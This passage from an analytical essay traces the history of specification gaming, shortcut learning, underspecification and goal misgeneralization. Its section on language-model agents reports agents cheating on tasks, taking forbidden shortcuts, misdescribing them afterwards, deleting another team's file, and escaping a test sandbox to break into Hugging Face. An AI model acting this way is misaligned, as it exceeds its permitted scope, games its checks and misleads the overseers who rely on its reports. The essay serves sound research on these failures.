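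"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains reward hacking with the example of a cleaning robot, not a genie. It says researchers can discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligence. Concern about future AI clearly influenced the choice of topic, but it is harder to see what stories about genies granting wishes contributed.

Later in 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark published what became the best-known example. An agent playing a boat-racing game earned reward for hitting targets along the course, so it circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. This behavior was hardly new, since the bicycle agent had also circled in 1998. Krakovna and colleagues themselves attribute the boat's behavior to poorly designed reward shaping, the problem that the 1999 theorem addresses. The example was valuable as an illustration that anyone could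 understand from a short video.

Both shared collections date from the spring of 2018. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and as far as they knew, nobody had published such a collection before. They compared simulated evolution to a genie that follows the letter of a request, and connected their examples to research on AI safety. About a month later, Krakovna posted a list of 30 examples from several sources, including theirs. She estimated that starting and maintaining the list took about ten hours over the first year or two. People shown a single example tend to reply that the designer could just close that loophole, but she found that this reply was less convincing to someone looking at fifty examples.

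In a 2020 essay, Krakovna and colleagues also explained why many researchers had not been concerned. Someone developing a learning algorithm wants to know whether it can find high-scoring behaviour, so exploiting a loophole is a good sign. It is a problem only for someone who wants the task done. They predicted that better algorithms will find loopholes that weaker ones miss, so designers will have to get better at specifying tasks as the algorithms improve. They listed three open problems: capturing what people mean by a task, avoiding or correcting mistaken assumptions about the setting, and stopping agents from tampering with the reward.

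| Year | Source | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Wiener | General warning about machines, with wish stories |
| 1975 | Kerr | General statement about organizations |
| 1983 | Lenat | Observations from Eurisko |
| 1984 | Minsky | Second warning, with wish stories |
| 1994 | Sims | Observation: creatures that fall over for speed |
| 1998 | Randløv and Alstrøm | Observation: the circling bicycle |
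| 1999 | Ng, Harada and Russell | Theorem and remedy for reward shaping |
| 2013 | Murphy | Observation: the paused Tetris game |
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | General category for machine learning, with causes and remedies |
| 2018 | Lehman and colleagues | Published collection of first-hand accounts |
| 2018–2020 | Krakovna and colleagues | Growing public list and a research agenda |

### Where the catalogue's examples came from

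A copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* with entries up to 2021 contains 62 cases. Of these, 26 cite sources from before 2016, the year *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. The real number of early cases is at least slightly higher. For example, the list gives a 2018 date for a tic-tac-toe program that competed in a university class in 1997. The program won by playing moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

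Only about eight of the 62 examples come from alignment research, even counting experiments on learning rewards from human feedback. The oldest of the eight is the boat race, so none of the early examples came from alignment researchers. The rest of the 62 come from simulated evolution, robotics, video games and hobbyists. One hobbyist rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalized it for hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back.

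These numbers depend on where the collectors looked as well as where the failures happened. Twelve of the 26 early cases came through Lehman and colleagues, who had appealed for cases on mailing lists for researchers in simulated evolution. A similar appeal to people who write scheduling software might have changed the proportions considerably.

Alignment researchers deserve much more credit for collecting examples of specification gaming than for discovering them. Several of the people whom the list credits with finding old examples, such as Stuart Armstrong, wrote about AI risk and searched for these examples because they thought them important. But the first published collection came mainly from researchers in simulated evolution, so the two communities should share the credit for the catalogue.

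It is still used. A 2026 course at the University of Illinois teaches the Lego example, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the alignment research institute MIRI, takes its early cases from the 2020 essay.

### Reading a modern idea into an old story

The most common mistake in this kind of search is to treat an old story as an instance of the modern idea because the two look alike. Eurisko's fleets, for example, defeated the intentions of whoever wrote the game's rules, but they gave Lenat what he wanted, which was to win the contest. The false authorship is a much better example of specification gaming, because the points were supposed to reward real contributions.

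Adrian Thompson's circuit from 1997 is another doubtful case. Thompson used simulated evolution to produce a circuit that distinguished two electrical signals perfectly, but it relied on peculiarities of one chip and worked only at the temperature of his laboratory. The list includes it as specification gaming, but Lehman and colleagues put it among the legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected. The case seems closest to shortcut learning, since the circuit did the job and failed only when conditions changed.

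The same goes for some networks that Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues evolved to learn which foods were poisonous. The experimenters had always presented food and poison in turn, so the networks could ignore the items and alternate between eating and not eating. Putting the items in random order solved the problem.

Matching words instead of ideas is even riskier. Vice quotes a 1949 text by Wiener saying that the genie "will not willingly go back in the bottle". A search for "genie" would move the origin of the wish analogy back by eleven years, but that text is about losing control of machines, not about wishes being taken literally. Wiener's 1960 article isn't entirely consistent either. It includes the genie from the *Arabian Nights* among its examples of literal-mindedness, although that genie has simply vowed to kill the fisherman who frees it.

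To sort the cases, we can ask what measure the designers set, what they wanted, and whether they noticed the difference at the time. Sims's falling creatures count as an earlier discovery because he rewarded speed, wanted locomotion, and changed the test once he saw the result. If only later readers noticed the difference, the case is evidence that the phenomenon existed, but not that anyone had discovered it. Some cases will remain unclear because, as Krakovna and colleagues admit, no objective test separates an undesirable trick from a brilliant solution, such as the unexpected move with which AlphaGo surprised Go experts in 2016.

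Hindsight makes this harder, because once we know about a loophole, it seems obvious that someone must have understood it. Lehman and colleagues ask their readers to allow for this when judging the original experimenters. Publication dates can mislead too. Vinge's *True Names* came out in 1981, but Minsky wrote his epilogue for the 1984 printing, so dating his warning by the novel puts it three years too early.

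Researchers may also have known about something without publishing it. In 2015, a careful reader of journals could have concluded that specification gaming was rare, although researchers in simulated evolution had been telling each other stories about it for years.

### Cheating by language-model agents

Researchers now measure the behaviour as well as collecting anecdotes about it. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. Differences this large, even within one company, suggest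 that developers have a good deal of control over the problem.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, used a different method in 2026. It had a language model read all of an agent's reasoning and actions during a test and flag any cheating. Because this monitor misses some cases, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests took forbidden shortcuts. When the testers asked about these shortcuts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time.

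The two organizations' rates aren't comparable because their definitions differ. The AI Security Institute counts an agent as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Amodei and colleagues would probably have called that a negative side effect, which they treated as a separate problem from reward hacking.

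The genie is also a poor model for much of this behaviour. A genie follows the letter of a request and ignores its spirit, but an agent that breaks an explicit rule doesn't follow the letter. Kerr's professors are a closer comparison, since the agent is told what the people in charge want, but the rewards in training may have favoured something else.

Commercial need probably explains most of the recent measurement. An article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), points out that companies increasingly leave agents to work unsupervised. Buyers want to know the risks of a particular model, and most of the public safety data comes from the developers. The article also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, escaped from a test environment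 and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Companies would have wanted to measure this kind of behavior even without the genie analogy.

The alignment literature did influence how people describe the problem. Gray Swan calls its test "Reward Hacking", the term that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* applied to the whole category, and files it under "loss of control", a long-standing concern of alignment researchers. Cawley (2026) raises a similar concern in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, treating small-scale cheating as a warning about what a model might do when more is at stake. That is a reason to test for cheating even on tasks where it does little harm, which a company interested only in its own losses might not do.

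Gray Swan's scenarios also look somewhat like the trip wires that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016. But software testers have long planted faults to see whether anyone catches them, so the resemblance doesn't show that the scenarios came from the trip wires.

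## Tracing citations: shortcut learning and underspecification

Publication dates show who described a failure first, but not whether later researchers learned of it from that work. Citations give some evidence about this, because authors usually list the work they drew on. If mainstream researchers got their ideas about shortcut learning and underspecification from alignment research, the papers by Geirhos and colleagues and by D'Amour and colleagues should contain some trace of that research.

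### How to trace a citation

The procedure has four steps.

1. Go backward through the paper's reference list and mark everything that comes from the community in question.
2. Go forward with a citation index such as Google Scholar, which lists the later papers that cite this one.
3. Find each citation in the text. Note which section it is in, what the sentence uses it for, and how often the paper returns to it.
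4. Classify it as a passing mention, background, a method used or an idea extended.

A passing mention is a citation that an author could delete without changing anything else in the paper. A background citation tells readers what was already known. A method used is something the authors borrowed, such as a dataset or a technique, and an idea extended is one they took further. Borrowed methods and extended ideas are good evidence that the earlier work influenced the later work. Background is weaker evidence, since authors often look it up after finishing the research.

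Counting citations is quicker than reading them in context, but it can mislead badly. In 1975 Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan went through the references in 30 physics papers and judged about two in five to be perfunctory. Forty years later, Xiaodan Zhu, Peter Turney and colleagues asked researchers which references had been essential to their own papers, and found that the best predictor was how many times the text mentioned a reference. A work mentioned only once is therefore unlikely to be central, but a single sentence can credit the idea behind a whole paper, so someone has to read the sentence.

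### The taxonomy of decision rules

To judge what Geirhos and colleagues owed to others, we need to know what they proposed. They sort decision rules by the tests that each rule passes. A decision rule is any way of getting from an input, such as a picture, to an answer. In their experiment with stars and moons, the rules fall into four groups:

- Some rules fail even on the training pictures. "Call it a star if there is a white pixel" is one, because the moons have white pixels too.
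- Overfitting rules get the training pictures right but fail on new pictures of the same kind, as a network would if it memorized each picture.
- Shortcuts also work on new pictures of the same kind, but fail when conditions change.
- The intended rule, which goes by shape, works in all these cases.

At least three rules would correctly classify all new pictures of the same kind: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Testing a network on more of these pictures would therefore not reveal which rule it had learned. Moving the shapes would show whether it relied on position, and changing their sizes would show whether it relied on the pixel count.

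The researchers trained two networks on the same 4,000 pictures. One was a simple network in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. It scored 100% in training but only 51.0% once the shapes could appear anywhere, where guessing would score 50%. The other was a convolutional network, which checks every part of a picture for the same patterns and so can't easily rely on position. It scored 100% both times. The training pictures made the shortcut possible, but each network's design determined whether it learned the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues add that the scoring formula and the training algorithm also make some rules easier to learn than others.

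"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" applies the same reasoning to systems that people might use in practice. One classifier seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify each scan's hospital, for example by a metal token in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. In the paper's taxonomy, this rule is a shortcut because it worked on new scans from the original hospitals.

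### Tracing Geirhos and colleagues backward

Many researchers had already described parts of this, and Geirhos and colleagues name five earlier terms for it.

| Older name | What it describes | Date of the work they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Clever Hans effect | Right answers that come from an unintended cue | 1911 |
| Covariate shift | Inputs change between training and use, while the right answer for each input stays the same | 2009 |
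| Dataset bias | A collection of examples differs systematically from the world it should represent | 2011 |
| Tank legend | A story about a network that was supposed to detect tanks | 2011 |
| Anti-causal learning | Predicting a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms | 2012 |

These aren't exact synonyms. Covariate shift and anti-causal learning describe the problem a system faces, dataset bias describes the data, and the horse and the tanks are examples of the resulting behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues' main contribution was to connect them and to argue that failures in image recognition, language, robotics and hiring software have a common explanation.

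The tank legend is the only name on the list with an alignment connection. In the usual version, an army trains a network to find tanks in photographs, but the tanks appear only in pictures taken on cloudy days, so the network learns to detect the weather. Yudkowsky told the story in 2008 as a warning about AI. Geirhos and colleagues cite a web essay in which Gwern Branwen, an independent writer whom many alignment researchers read, argues that the story is probably an urban legend. It is debatable whether the essay counts as an alignment source, but this makes little difference here because the citation only supplies one name in a list, and their argument doesn't depend on it.

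The paper's 143 references include only one clear piece of alignment research, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper cites it once, as the source of the term "reward hacking", in a paragraph about agents. Without that paragraph, the paper would show shortcuts in one fewer area, but its taxonomy, experiment and recommendations would be unchanged. The citation is somewhere between a passing mention and background.

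Geirhos and colleagues annotated eleven of their references with a sentence about why the work matters. The eleven include the collection of anecdotes from simulated evolution by Lehman and colleagues, but not *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They also cite the collection for the point that machines exploit loopholes by following the letter of a reward and not its spirit. Lehman and colleagues had compared simulated evolution to a genie, so the analogy with wishes may have reached this paper through them, though it would have affected only two or three sentences.

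A keyword search for "alignment" would have given a different impression, because the paper's conclusion includes the phrase "a better alignment between learned and intended solutions". The phrase need not come from alignment research, since "alignment" is also an ordinary word. The paper uses it in that ordinary sense elsewhere, when comparing a network's decision rules with a person's.

### Rats and pupils

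Geirhos and colleagues did have guiding analogies, but they came from psychology and education. One was the story of the rats that smelled the paint. The other was about two pupils, Alice and Bob. Alice tries to understand the history of Hannibal's wars, while Bob memorizes the chapter the night before the exam. Bob does well because the exam question is how many elephants Hannibal had, but he would struggle with a question that required an explanation.

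In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a simpler one would do. Geirhos and colleagues adapt this rule to machine learning, advising against crediting a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can explain its results. They also draw on the finding from education that essay questions discourage rote learning, and compare essays to out-of-distribution tests, which use data from different conditions than the training data.

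We should be as sceptical of these analogies as of the ones in alignment. Several of the paper's authors had been running out-of-distribution tests for years, so they probably used the comparison with essay questions to explain something they already did. Morgan's rule is more likely to have contributed something, because it gives researchers a default assumption and a reason for it.

Even if nobody had compared AI training to evolution or to a genie, people could have used the examples of the rats and the pupils to explain how a system passes a test without learning what the test was for. But neither of those examples draws attention to the possibility that a system will skilfully pursue a goal of its own after conditions change. If the analogy with evolution contributed anything extra, it was probably attention to that possibility.

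### Tracing Geirhos and colleagues forward

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) later took up the idea in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, asking why networks rely on some features of the data more than others. They distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it).

To separate reliability from ease of extraction, the researchers generated artificial data with a core feature that gave the right answer 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that they could make less reliable but easier to extract. A statistically ideal classifier uses both to some extent, so they measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did. Networks could prefer the shortcut even when it was the less reliable feature. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while models that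 only add up weighted inputs had hardly any. In a test with images, an object could become a shortcut just by being larger.

Hermann and colleagues cite the 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues three times, all as background. Two of the citations are in long lists of earlier work, and the third credits the paper with the word "shortcut", which they say is largely synonymous with the older word "spurious". By contrast, they write that they are building on a 2022 study by Wolff and Wolff, which found that networks tend to classify a picture by whichever object covers more pixels. They also copy that study's method of varying object size, so it counts as both an idea extended and a method used.

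Geirhos and colleagues may still have influenced the research. One of their four closing recommendations was to find out what makes a solution easy to learn, which is what Hermann and colleagues did. But Hermann and colleagues also cite several other groups that had been studying the same question, so it is hard to say that the recommendation prompted their paper. The name is the clearest thing their paper took from Geirhos and colleagues.

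### Equally good models that behave differently

D'Amour and colleagues start from a set of models that an ordinary test can't tell apart. We can write it like this:

F* = all models f in F for which R(f) ≤ R_min + ε

F is the set of models that a training process could produce. R(f) is the average error of model f on new data of the same kind as the training data, R_min is the lowest error that any model in F achieves, and ε is a difference too small to matter. F* is the set of models in F whose error is within ε of R_min. A process is underspecified when it could return many members of F*. In the stars and moons example, F* could include rules based on shape, position and the number of white pixels, since none of them makes errors on ordinary test pictures.

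D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose cases are growing at a rate of 0.2 per day. An illness with β = 0.4 and D = 5 fits this rate (0.4 − 1/5 = 0.2), and so does one with β = 0.3 and D = 10 (0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2). But if the epidemic runs its course, about 15% of people are infected at the peak in the five-day case, and about 30% in the ten-day case. A health service could not tell from the early data which peak to prepare for.

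They then looked for the same problem in large neural networks. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The change of seed therefore made little difference to accuracy on ordinary photographs but a noticeable difference on pixelated ones. The effect was smaller when the researchers changed the brightness of the photographs instead, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

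The experiment shows how underspecification differs from shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues emphasize that networks reliably prefer whatever is easiest to learn, so anyone who understood the preference could predict the mistake, whereas D'Amour and colleagues emphasize that the choice can be arbitrary. A developer who trains a model twice may get two different weaknesses and have no reason to notice. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a plain-language account of the work, similarly notes that developers can fix well-known problems, such as badly chosen training data, and still see behaviour vary from one training run to the next.

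### Where the idea of underspecification came from

D'Amour and colleagues connect their work to research on Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described a "Rashomon effect", in which very different models fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, where witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. A Rashomon set contains all models nearly as good as the best one, so F* is essentially a Rashomon set. Predictive multiplicity means that models with similar accuracy give conflicting predictions about individual cases, such as whether a particular person will commit another crime.

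D'Amour and colleagues extended the central concept of the earlier work, a set of equally good models that disagree, by showing how much the disagreement can matter when conditions change. They found examples in photographs, medical imaging, language processing, genetics and predictions from patients' health records. They also cite Geirhos and colleagues, mostly as background on shortcuts.

The November 2020 version of the paper has 139 references, and none of them is to alignment research, even though Hubinger and colleagues had published their red-door example the year before. In that example too, two rules fit the training mazes equally well but later lead to different behavior. Alignment researchers therefore had a version of the idea in print, but there is no sign that D'Amour and colleagues got theirs from it. They also didn't need to, because Breiman's work came 18 years before the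 red-door example.

The reference list in the 2020 version is better evidence of what D'Amour and colleagues had in mind when they did the research than the list in the 2022 journal version. Authors often add references before publication because reviewers ask for them, so a reference that first appears in the 2022 version might show only that someone recommended it.

Teney and colleagues later proposed a way to measure underspecification in *Predicting Is Not Understanding* (2022). They trained several models on the same task and forced each to rely on different features. The more models they could train this way, the more underspecified the task. Ordinary training missed most of the features they found. They also concluded that test scores on familiar data cannot identify the model that will do best in new conditions without further assumptions. Their work does not use analogies to evolution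 or wishes.

### Ideas too familiar to cite

A missing citation can mean that an idea had no influence, or that it had so much influence that people no longer bother to cite it. The sociologist Robert Merton called the second case obliteration by incorporation. In the experiment with stars and moons, for example, Geirhos and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, an algorithm that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014. They name it in an appendix without a reference, so someone who relied on the reference list would miss Kingma and Ba's contribution.

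This is common in physics. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, used software to find phrases in physics papers that clearly refer to a particular discovery, then looked for papers that used such a phrase without citing the work that introduced the discovery. They found these hidden citations for 343 topics. On average, a founding paper had about as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. The researchers call their figures for individual papers provisional. They also found that the more often physicists discussed a topic, the less likely they were to cite its source.

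These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a missing citation should change our minds:

new odds of independence = old odds × (chance of no citation if independent ÷ chance of no citation if influenced)

Suppose we initially think it equally likely that a paper was or was not influenced by some earlier work. If it was not influenced, it almost certainly doesn't cite that work, so the chance of a missing citation is about 1. If it was influenced, the physics figures suggest a chance of about one half. A missing citation then raises the odds of independence from 1:1 to 2:1, or from 50% to about 67%. If influenced papers omit the citation only one time in ten, the odds rise to 10:1. Machine learning researchers may cite differently from physicists, but in either case a missing citation is evidence of independence but does not prove it.

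The result also depends on how closely someone reads the articles. *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation* examined the phrase "evolutionarily stable strategy", which the biologist John Maynard Smith made famous. It means a way of behaving that no rare alternative can displace once most of a population has adopted it. In database records, the share of articles that used the phrase without citing one of its original sources peaked at 62% in 2002. Many authors had cited someone instead of Maynard Smith, so the shares were lower when the study checked the passages themselves and counted any citation attached to the phrase. Those shares also showed no clear trend.

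The same thing happens in physics, where authors often cite a textbook or a review instead of the original discovery. Meng and colleagues found that for most of the topics they examined in detail, about 60% of the papers with hidden citations cited another paper that did cite the original. The references of the references are therefore worth checking. D'Amour and colleagues cite Geirhos and colleagues, who cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so two citations connect underspecification to alignment research. But the first citation is a source on shortcuts and the second is a source for "reward hacking", so neither passes on an idea about equally good models.

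Searching for hidden citations is much harder when an idea has no distinctive name. The method used by Meng and colleagues requires a phrase that points to one or a few papers, and they note that even "quantum mechanics" is too general. If a researcher once read a comparison between AI and a genie and remembered only that objectives can go wrong, their papers would contain no such phrase to search for. Names also tend to come after the discovery. For 78.8% of the founding papers in physics, the phrase people now use for the discovery doesn't appear in the paper's title or abstract.

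### Forums, conversations and unknown predecessors

Alignment research's influence is hard to trace through citations because much of the work first appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong. Traditional citation indexes don't cover these, and some authors hesitate to cite a forum post in a scientific paper even if it gave them an idea. Mainstream researchers do sometimes cite informal writing, as Geirhos and colleagues did with Branwen's essay, but we can't tell how often they read it without citing it.

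Conversations are even harder to trace. Nicholas Rawlins told the story of the rats to Felix Wichmann, one of Geirhos's co-authors, in the early 1990s. Wichmann confirmed it by email in November 2019, and the paper records this in a footnote. Without that footnote, readers could not have traced the story, one of the paper's two main analogies, to its source. D'Amour and colleagues could easily have had similar conversations about alignment, since most of them worked at Google. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, three of whom also worked there when it appeared in 2016. There is no evidence that any such conversation shaped the work on underspecification, but we could not rule it out from a reference list.

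Authors may also not know that someone has had their idea before. At the end of their paper, Geirhos and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers could learn from economists about designing management incentives that don't reward shortcuts. They give no reference, although Kerr's article on rewarding one thing while hoping for another had made this problem well known in management research 45 years earlier. They may have reached the comparison independently, without having come across the article, or they may have thought the point too familiar to need a source, in which case Kerr might have influenced them indirectly. We can't tell which from the reference list.

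Counting courtesy citations would give alignment research too much credit, the opposite of the mistake that ignoring hidden citations might cause. Authors cite colleagues, possible reviewers and famous papers out of politeness or caution, sometimes without having read them closely. If a paper on robustness mentions *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in its opening sentence and never returns to it, the citation shows that the authors knew alignment research existed, but not that they would have done anything differently without it.

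A paper's acknowledgements can supply some of the evidence missing from its citations. Geirhos and colleagues thank German and Canadian public research funders and a research agency of the US intelligence services, but no alignment organization, whereas the coin experiment had alignment funding. Together with their citations, this suggests that they would have written much the same paper if nobody had been working on alignment. The case is stronger for D'Amour and colleagues because it doesn't depend only on what they left out. The sources they name already contain their central idea, so an unknown alignment source would explain little.

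## Testing whether a new name added anything: goal misgeneralization

Alignment researchers named the coin agent's failure "goal misgeneralization", although mainstream researchers already had two terms that seem to cover it. To find out whether the new name added anything, we have to compare the ideas behind the terms, because citations can show whether one group of researchers learned from the other but not whether they were studying different things.

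### The jangle fallacy and four tests

The jangle fallacy, named by the psychologist Truman Kelley in 1927, is the mistake of assuming that two things differ because their names do. Its counterpart, the jingle fallacy, is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. Psychologists still argue over examples such as grit, which roughly means perseverance towards long-term goals and became famous as a predictor of success. In 2017 Marcus Credé and colleagues found that people's grit scores correlated so strongly with their scores for conscientiousness, a much older idea, that the two might be nearly the same thing.

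Four tests help to tell a useful new term from a renaming:

- **Distinction:** does the term separate cases that the old terms put together?
- **Prediction:** does someone who uses it expect a different result in some situation?
- **Experiment:** did it lead anyone to run a test that nobody had run?
- **Remedy:** does it call for a different fix?

A term can pass some of these tests and fail others. The distinction test is the easiest to pass, because anyone can define a term narrowly. A term for shortcut learning in models with an even number of layers would separate cases that "shortcut learning" groups together, so a distinction should count only if the difference between the cases matters. The experiment test depends on a term's history as well as its meaning. A muddled idea can lead to a good experiment, and it deserves credit for that even if the experimenters later drop the idea.

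### From natural selection to video games

The analogy with evolution is older than the 2016 discussions that Langosco and colleagues cite. The LessWrong Wiki page *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a message that Wei Dai, a computer engineer, sent to a mailing list on 31 December 2003. In his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why evolution had produced brains that would invent condoms, and pointed out that nobody before the 20th century had an explicit concept of genetic fitness.

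In 2016, Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in *Optimization daemons*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital. He wrote that a process searching very hard for something that scores well could produce a new optimizer with its own goals, which he called a daemon. In this sense, humans are daemons of natural selection. But he also wrote that the optimization pressure in all systems at the time seemed too weak to create daemons, and that a small, simple neural network would probably never contain one. A reader who took this literally had no reason to run an experiment in 2016.

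Christiano's post from the same year is a more distant precursor. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* explains Christiano's argument that the universal prior may be "malign". The universal prior is an idealized way of making predictions that considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to shorter ones. Christiano worried that some of those programs could contain intelligent beings with an interest in distorting the predictions, which is a very different problem from an agent running past a coin.

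Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the word "daemon", partly because they thought it made the systems sound too human. They called a trained system that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search. They called a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training score on the training data but not elsewhere. In that case, they wrote, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

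They also distinguished the objective inside a system from its behavioural objective, which is whatever the system appears to be pursuing. This distinction was important for the later experiments because researchers could watch where an agent went but couldn't read an internal objective off its network. Langosco and colleagues kept the behavioural objective and dropped the requirement of internal search.

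Meanwhile, other alignment researchers were naming closely related ideas. In 2018 Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which a system stops behaving capably, from malign ones, in which it capably pursues the wrong objective. Langosco and colleagues suggest the distinction first became explicit in 2019, but Christiano seems to have drawn it about a year earlier. Also in 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues wrote of a "reward-result gap".

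| Year | Name | Used by | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Optimization daemon | Arbital | A new optimizer that arises inside a heavily optimized system |
| 2018 | Malign failure | Christiano | Capable pursuit of an unintended objective in new conditions |
| 2018 | Reward-result gap | Leike and colleagues | Any difference between what a model was trained for and what it seems to pursue |
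| 2019 | Pseudo-alignment | Hubinger and colleagues | An internal objective that matches the score only on training data |
| 2020 | Objective robustness failure | Hubinger | Capable behaviour with the wrong objective in new conditions |
| 2022 | Goal misgeneralization | Shah and colleagues | The same, with or without internal search |

Alignment researchers had two terms for the same phenomenon before anyone compared their terms with mainstream ones. The first public version of the coin paper used "objective robustness failure". Langosco and colleagues later switched to "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah had proposed, partly to avoid having two terms.

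As the idea became easier to test, it also moved further from the analogy. A human brain searches through plans, so it fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer quite well, but the coin agent may just have learned to press "right" and jump over obstacles.

### The same analogy with a different lesson

Reinforcement learning researchers drew the comparison with evolution in 2010, after Yudkowsky's essay and before his Arbital page. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues asked why animals explore and play when these activities don't directly produce offspring. They gave each agent a fitness score, which stood for reproductive success, and searched for the reward that would lead the agent to the highest fitness by the end of its life.

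In one experiment, an agent looked for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, another appeared out of sight at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. An agent rewarded only for eating ate about 1 worm on average, because it kept predicting food where it had found food before and got stuck. An agent that moved at random ate about 61. With the best reward the researchers found, which mainly rewarded the agent for doing things it had not done recently, it ate about 409.

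A proxy goal, which stands in for the real goal, therefore led to much higher fitness than the real goal did. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who had made a similar argument about why people value food and sex and not just the number of their descendants.

These results are consistent with the alignment version. Singh and colleagues tested each reward in the same kinds of environment they had selected it for, so the proxy could not diverge from fitness. The alignment researchers asked what happens when the environment changes. The analogy was available to both groups, but only the alignment researchers were worried about capable systems in unfamiliar conditions, and this worry seems to have led them to ask a different question. Langosco and colleagues draw on the earlier work when they suggest that agents learn proxies partly because proxies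 give more frequent feedback than the real goal.

### What the experiments found

Langosco and colleagues adapted games from Procgen, a set of simple video games that generates new levels automatically, and generally trained each agent on 100,000 levels. That much variety normally prevents an agent from memorizing the levels, but it wasn't enough in the coin game, because every level had the coin at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it in new levels, and randomizing its place in more of the training levels helped further.

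In the original failure, the agent could have learned either to move right or to reach the wall at the end of each level. To test which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. A single training run had therefore produced different proxies in the part that chose actions and the part that evaluated them.

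Shah's team at DeepMind repeated the coin experiment with a different training algorithm. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that their agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it usually hit visible coins by accident. Placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make a new agent find coins throughout the level.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line was in the way), so it usually followed colour instead of shape. This wasn't obviously a mistake, since nothing in training determined whether the colour or the shape mattered. The researchers call it goal misgeneralization only "if" the agent was supposed to collect lines.

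The experiment most like the evolutionary story involved keys and chests. An agent picked up keys, each of which opened one chest, and received a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it got distracted by the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying, and spent the rest of the game trying to collect them. People's taste for rich food was similarly useful when food was scarce and is much less useful in a supermarket.

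### Telling a wrong goal from lost ability

All these agents seemed to be pursuing something, but a strict definition has to specify what "seemed" means. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's behaviour. One treats it as an agent with a goal, and the other as a device that follows a fixed rule, such as "turn left at every wall". They calculate how likely the behaviour would be under each explanation:

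p_agent(τ) = sum over all goals R of p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over all devices d of p(τ | d) × η(d)

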